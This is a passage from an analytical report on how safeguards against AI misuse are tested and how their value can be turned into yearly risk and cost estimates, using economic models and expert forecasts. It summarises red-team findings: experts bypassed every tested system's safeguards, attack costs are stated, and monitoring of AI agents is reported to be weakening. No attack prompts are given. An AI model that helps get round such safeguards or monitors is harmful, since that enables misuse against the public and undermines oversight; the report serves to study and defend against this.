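AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025, and its experts found a general way past the safeguards of every system they attacked. The effort needed had risen sharply for the best-defended requests. For biological misuse, experts needed ten minutes to bypass one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to bypass those of another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of request were often much easier to bypass. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance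 to attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of finding a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was under $300 for each of two models. The testers found no such method for the other two and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The tests represented a low-effort attacker, and an expert found about ten times as many methods for some models. The difference in cost between models supports the displacement argument, because an attacker who can't afford to break one model can switch to another that costs under $300 to break.

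Tests on other subjects have been less reassuring. In a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help to users posing as terrorists, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

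Safeguards also have to restrain more capable models than they did a year ago. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. If the public versions block the same share of attacks as before, the attacks that get through can now do more harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let developers monitor AI agents are weakening, so a monitor may not keep the failure probability measured last year.

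None of these tests measures the share of severe attacks that safeguards stop. Their results are in hours of work, dollars or percentages of answers. The worked case's 50%, 90% and 99% levels for that share are therefore assumptions.

### From a safeguard test to a yearly rate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to convert the results of a safeguard test into a yearly risk. The method covers novices who spend more than two weeks on one kind of attack.

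Experts first write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. The developer then pays a red team, people who pose as attackers, to get those requests answered despite the safeguards, and records how long it takes. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which it estimates in a separate test. The total is the delay that the safeguards impose on an attacker. Some attackers will give up before spending that long.

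If novices make *a* attempts a year, *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the yearly rate of successful attacks is

*a* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral averages the chance of success over people willing to spend different amounts of time attempting misuse. Safeguards lower this average by increasing the time needed to reach any given chance of success. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk with the protected AI and subtract the risk without the AI, so the result doesn't include risk that would exist anyway.

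A simpler invented example uses a single amount of work instead of the smooth curves. Suppose 100 novices try each year, and those who do all the work needed have a 2% chance of success.

| Invented example | Work needed | Share who persist | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 weeks | 4% | 0.08 |
| AI without safeguards | 10 weeks | 50% | 1.00 |
| AI with safeguards | 30 weeks | 5% | 0.10 |

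Safeguards cut the number of attacks the AI adds from 0.92 to 0.02 a year, a 98% reduction, and cut the total number of attacks by 90%. The result depends heavily on how many people would persist for 30 weeks, which testing the AI cannot measure. If 10% would, the protected AI adds 0.12 attacks a year instead of 0.02.

Someone may also find a bypass after release and share it, which would raise the risk almost to its level without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices still needed time to finish their work. A developer who responded within a month would be in time. They acknowledge that this argument fails for harms that an attacker can cause quickly, which probably include many cyberattacks. They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Unlike Righetti's model, it assumes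 that AI doesn't change the number of attempts.

When testers bypass a safeguard, they show that someone with their skill, time and money could get the model to answer. They don't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it, as AISI notes about its own results. A real attacker may also be less skilled than the testers.

Even if 300 independent attempts to bypass a safeguard all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt by the rule of three. At that rate, thousands of attempts by the public would produce dozens of successes, and attackers who search for methods that work could succeed more often.

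## Forecasts at different levels of safeguard investment

The worked case has not yet included the cost of each safeguard level. A regulator deciding whether to require strong safeguards needs forecasts of the event rate with and without them, and an estimate of their cost.

### Defining an investment level

A forecaster can define a level of investment by money, staff, measures adopted or time spent on outside testing before release. Money is the easiest to compare with losses, but companies can spend the same amount on different things, and a company can raise its reported safety budget by relabelling work it already does. Staff numbers have the same weaknesses. Testing time is easy to verify, but it helps only if the developer fixes what the testers find. A list of measures is the most directly related to the rate of severe events, because a forecaster can ask how often each measure would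 stop an attack.

It therefore seems best to define a level of safeguard investment by its measures, then state the cost, staff and time they require. The definition should also name the developers it covers. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers already have the tools to make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, and that most of the danger comes from less protected closed models and from open-weight models. If so, another $100 million would reduce the danger much less at the best-protected company than at the worst-protected one.

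| Worked case (invented) | Present | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures at the covered developers | refusal training, some monitoring | also identity checks and monitoring of all high-risk requests | also human review of high-risk requests |
| Safety staff | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| Outside testing before release | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Extra cost per year, compared with present | none | $100 million | $243 million |
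| Share of attacks through covered models that safeguards stop | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The last row is the hardest to estimate. An analyst would need to know how much several developers spent on each safeguard and what share of attack attempts succeeded before and after that spending. Nothing close to this data exists. The international report quoted by Computer Weekly says it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, which is a simpler question than how much protection each dollar buys. In AISI's tests, models took longer to break when more effort had gone into their defences, but taking longer to break in a test does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

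A simple comparison of companies could make safety spending appear to increase incidents, because the companies with the most capable models probably spend the most on safety and also attract the most attackers.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Without data, economists assume a curve that links spending to protection. The best-known example comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, who considered a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance of success once the firm has spent *z*. The firm's expected gain is

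(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that perfectly safe information stays safe and that an attack's chance of success is *v* if the firm spends nothing. They also assume that each extra dollar lowers this chance by less than the one before, but that enough money can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes. The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

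They worked out the best amount for two families of curves, *v*/(*az* + 1)ᵇ and *v*^(*az* + 1). In both, it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*, and it is usually much lower. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, notes that a simpler curve has the same limit. On this curve each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so *S* = *v* exp(−*kz*), and the best amount is

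*z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*.

The firm's optimal spending, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* = *kvL*. This share peaks at 1/e when *y* equals e. It is smaller when protection is very cheap, because a small sum removes nearly all the risk, and when protection is very expensive, because the firm does better to accept most of the risk.

In the second family of curves, spending hardly lowers *v* when it is close to 1, so a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information rather than the most vulnerable. The same could be true of safeguards built into open-weight models, since users can remove them.

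The 37% limit holds widely but not always. Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, it approaches 100%. Spending that much can make sense if a fixed sum would eliminate a threat entirely, since the firm should then pay almost any price below the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% result to many other curves. Even where the limit holds, the best amount to spend may be lower.

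Several of the model's assumptions fit severe AI events badly. It holds the chance of an attack fixed, so it leaves out displacement, and it considers only one threat. It also assumes that the firm cares only about average losses, which is why Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend it for public assets or catastrophic losses. The firm in the model pays for all the damage, whereas an AI developer pays for safeguards that mostly protect other people. Saeri and colleagues note that when developers compete, one that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost, while the benefit goes to society at large.

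### What economists would spend on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes society's side of the problem. His curve has the same exponential shape, but with a floor that money can't lower:

extinction risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ exp(−*kx*).

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *x* is the amount spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over a decade, half of it is removable, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If a life is valued at $10 million, the figure US agencies commonly use, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

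On Jones's curve, that sum lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%. The spending is still worthwhile in the model because, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. When Jones varied the inputs at random, the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases, even with no weight on future generations. The cases below 1% combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones's formula implies that, with the other baseline values unchanged, the best level of spending is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. Forecasters' estimates of extinction risk lie on both sides of that figure, so the choice of forecast can determine whether the model recommends spending a large share of GDP or nothing.

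*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if that risk is only about 1%, the low end of AI experts' estimates. It notes that spending on AI safety research is close to zero as a share of GDP and concludes that underinvestment is "colossal". But the calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so it gives the value of a perfect safeguard, which is an upper limit on what to pay for a real one.

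Neither study measured how much spending reduces risk. Jones let the share of removable risk eliminated by spending a year's GDP vary from zero to 99%, a reasonable range given how little anyone knows. The percentages also don't apply to billion-dollar attacks, where far less is at stake than everyone's life, so the shape of the curve is more useful there than the results.

### The biorisk panel

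Another approach is to ask experts how particular safeguards would change a risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

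| Condition | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% forecast should be compared with the 1.25% forecast, not the 1.5% one, because both assume the same ability to synthesise influenza. On that comparison, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The safeguards were a requirement to keep the most advanced models' weights closed, protections against jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast assumes all of these together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The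 generalist forecasters' estimates of the risk from greater AI ability were similar to the experts'.

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which had the same median of 0.3%, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. That survey's definition also included accidents such as laboratory leaks, which safeguards on AI models would do little to prevent.

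To weigh the safeguards against their cost, a regulator has to put a dollar value on the reduction in risk. Lowering the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is worth $8.5 billion a year. A forecaster who divided every forecast by 60, to match the lower quartile in the later survey, would get about $140 million.

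The estimated harm also depends on the assumed death toll. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, AI raises the probability by the same 0.85 percentage points, but Righetti allows for epidemics that kill millions. The result is 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, which is about twelve times as much for the same change in probability.

### The MIT panel

The MIT panel of 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between September and November 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk in their field over the following five years.

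Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five and was at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
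| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The intervals show uncertainty about the panel's average, not how far individual experts disagreed.

These probabilities are surprisingly high compared with LEAP's. The LEAP experts' answers imply a 15.5% chance of an AI-driven harm event by 2031. The MIT panel's probability is higher for weapons and cyberattacks alone, though it should be lower because the panel's death threshold is far higher than LEAP's and its dollar threshold is the same.

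The wide definition of catastrophe, which spans ten areas of harm, probably explains part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A loss of $50 billion fell between two categories. Experts may also have counted harm that accumulates gradually. Losses from cyber-enabled crime at the level the FBI recorded in 2025 would exceed $100 billion within five years without any single large attack, though AI is involved in only some of that crime.

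The choice of panellists and the use of means probably also affected the published figures. The MIT panellists rated only risks in their own fields, which may be the risks that worry them most, and a few very high answers can raise a mean. Converting the figures into yearly rates of severe events would therefore be a mistake. Adding them up or treating the risks as independent would also be wrong, because Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated. If 24 risks of at least 5% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 71% even with mitigations, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask panellists for that overall probability.

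"Pragmatic mitigations" is also too vague to serve as an investment level. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor answers to a number that even experts can't interpret. They accept that this may have led experts to imagine different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost. The probabilities fell most for some of the risks that started highest, but this may only be because they had further to fall. Some reduction was almost inevitable, since the same people rated both scenarios and knew that one included extra protection.

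Naming the measures, as the biorisk panel did, is better for deciding on a policy. AIRO could easily do this every week, but the conditional forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute describes vary the speed of AI progress rather than the safeguards. The institute says these forecasts can also be used to study policy interventions.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

When forecasters estimate the rate of attacks if companies invest heavily in safeguards, they have to imagine why companies would do so. One likely reason is that AI has turned out to be very dangerous. The forecast could then be higher with heavy investment than without it, even if the safeguards work well.

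As an invented example, suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or less dangerous. Under present safeguards, there would be an average of 0.20 severe attacks a year if it is very dangerous and 0.04 if it is less dangerous. Strong safeguards would cut either rate by 43%, as in the worked case without displacement. Companies have an 80% chance of adopting them if AI is very dangerous and a 20% chance if it is less dangerous.

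| Invented example | Present safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate if AI is very dangerous | 0.20 | 0.114 |
| Rate if AI is less dangerous | 0.04 | 0.023 |
| Conditional forecast | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Forecast if a regulator imposes the level at random | 0.12 | 0.068 |

The conditional forecast is a third higher with strong safeguards because companies are more likely to adopt them in dangerous worlds. The last row shows the causal effect by keeping the chance of each kind of world at 50%. A conditional forecast can also overstate the benefit of safeguards if the companies that invest heavily in them also avoid risks in other ways, because it includes the effect of those other precautions.

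Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecaster in 2025 who might expect a worse economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because a bad economy would help them win. The proposed remedy is to add background variables, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a language model. At least one company does something similar, though no study has shown how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

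Even a precise conditional forecast can be a poor guide to whether safeguards are needed. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, specifies a condition, an outcome, a deadline, a place and the AI's role in the harm. The example question is whether, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, an incident in which access to the model played a substantial part will kill at least a million people by June 2029. Anyone could settle that question fairly, but OpenAI would be more likely to omit the safeguards if tests had found the model useless for biology, so a low forecast might mainly reflect the model's weakness in biology rather than a low need for safeguards.

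Abaluck agrees that forecasts of a policy's effects are more relevant to decisions, but thinks they depend heavily on the policy's details. A conditional forecast can still show that some action is needed without showing which one.

An organiser can reduce the problem by stating why the condition holds. For example, the organiser might specify that a court orders every covered developer to adopt the strong measures on 1 January for reasons unrelated to recent incidents, and that AI's abilities and the number of attackers on that date are the same at both safeguard levels. The question should leave open how attackers react afterwards, since displacement is part of the safeguards' effect. Asking the same people about both levels, in random order, would give each person's estimate of the effect.

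An explicit causal model makes the same separation. In Righetti's model, capable AI raises the share of science graduates who could synthesise a virus from about 1% to 11%. An analyst can represent a safeguard by lowering that share without changing the numbers that describe attackers' intentions. Changing the input this way is not evidence about how dangerous the world is. The analyst still has to judge how far the safeguard lowers the share and whether it changes anything else.

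The biorisk panel's questions about AI's abilities have a similar weakness. Experts told to assume that AI scores highly on a virology test may infer that it has many other dangerous abilities, though the score itself doesn't cause epidemics. OpenAI's o3 model reached that score by April 2025, while most participants had expected it after 2030, but novices with mid-2025 models had no significant advantage in the Active Site trial. The 1.5% forecast therefore shouldn't be read as the risk once a model reaches that score.

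Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the condition may never occur. The median expert on LEAP gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2028 and a 75% chance that one would by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the 2028 estimate is right, a forecast that assumes such a restriction by then has a 75% chance of never being tested.

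### Comparing investments in the worked case

The worked case uses a causal model of safeguards, so changing the safeguard level doesn't alter beliefs about the underlying danger. The baseline is the pool's mean rate, 0.136 severe attacks a year before rounding. If attack sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1 and no attack can cost more than $20 billion, the average severe attack costs about $3.2 billion, rounded here to $3 billion. Expected losses under present safeguards are therefore about $408 million a year.

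Strong safeguards would lower the mean rate to 0.077 and save about $176 million a year. Very strong safeguards would save another $40 million. If half of the stopped attacks succeed by another route, the savings shrink to $69 million and $16 million.

The costs are calculated on the assumption that each extra dollar stops the same fraction of the attacks that still get through, as in Jones's curve. Cutting the share that gets through from 50% to 10% is a fivefold reduction and costs $100 million. Cutting it from 10% to 1% is a tenfold reduction, so it costs ln(10)/ln(5) times as much, or $143 million.

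| Worked case (invented): rate under present safeguards | Present to strong, cost $100 million | The same, half displaced | Strong to very strong, cost $143 million | The same, half displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 (5th percentile) | $13 million | $5 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| 0.07 (median) | $90 million | $36 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| **0.136 (mean)** | **$176 million** | **$69 million** | **$40 million** | **$16 million** |
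| 0.45 (95th percentile) | $582 million | $229 million | $131 million | $52 million |

Very strong safeguards would cost more than they save even at the 95th percentile event rate, and the pooled distribution gives only about a 4% chance of a rate high enough to justify them.

The case for strong safeguards is less clear. Without displacement, they have a 46% chance of paying for themselves, which requires a rate above 0.077. They still save an average of $76 million a year more than they cost, because the savings are so large if the rate is high. A regulator who used the median rate would reject them, but at the mean rate they are worthwhile as long as less than about a third of the stopped attacks succeed elsewhere.

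Displacement could thus be a better subject for research than the rate itself. If no displacement and 50% displacement are equally likely, adopting strong safeguards gives an average net gain of about $22 million a year. A regulator who knew which was true would adopt them only if there was no displacement, for an average gain of $38 million a year, so finding out would be worth about $15 million a year.

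The protection that $100 million buys is just as uncertain. Without displacement, the safeguards break even if they stop 73% of attacks through covered models instead of the assumed 90%. With displacement, a regulator's decision could depend on the assumed cap on losses, which concerns attacks far larger than any in the record. Raising the cap from $20 billion to $100 billion increases the average loss to about $4.7 billion and the saving from $69 million to $107 million, which is just enough to cover the cost.

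If spending can be set at any amount rather than a few fixed levels, and no attacks are displaced, Gordon and Loeb's rule gives a best extra amount of $78 million a year. Safeguards would then stop 86% of attacks through covered models. That spending is 36% of the $220 million that better safeguards could still save, just under the model's limit. The net gain is $79 million, compared with $76 million from strong safeguards, so the exact amount matters little. If half of the stopped attacks are displaced, the best extra amount falls to $21 million and the net gain to $4 million. If the true rate were 0.010, the best extra amount would be zero.

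The same calculation shows why developers might spend less on safeguards than a regulator would want. If they paid for less than about 28% of the damage from severe attacks, even the first extra dollar they spent would save them less than a dollar, so they would have no financial reason to go beyond present safeguards.

These figures leave out smaller attacks. With an exponent of 1, the 40 recorded attacks imply about $610 million a year in damage from attacks between $10 million and $1 billion, which is more than the expected damage from severe attacks. If strong safeguards worked equally well against these smaller attacks, the total saving would be about $440 million without displacement and $173 million with it, well above the cost in both cases. But small-scale fraudsters may switch tools more easily, so a regulator should estimate their displacement separately.
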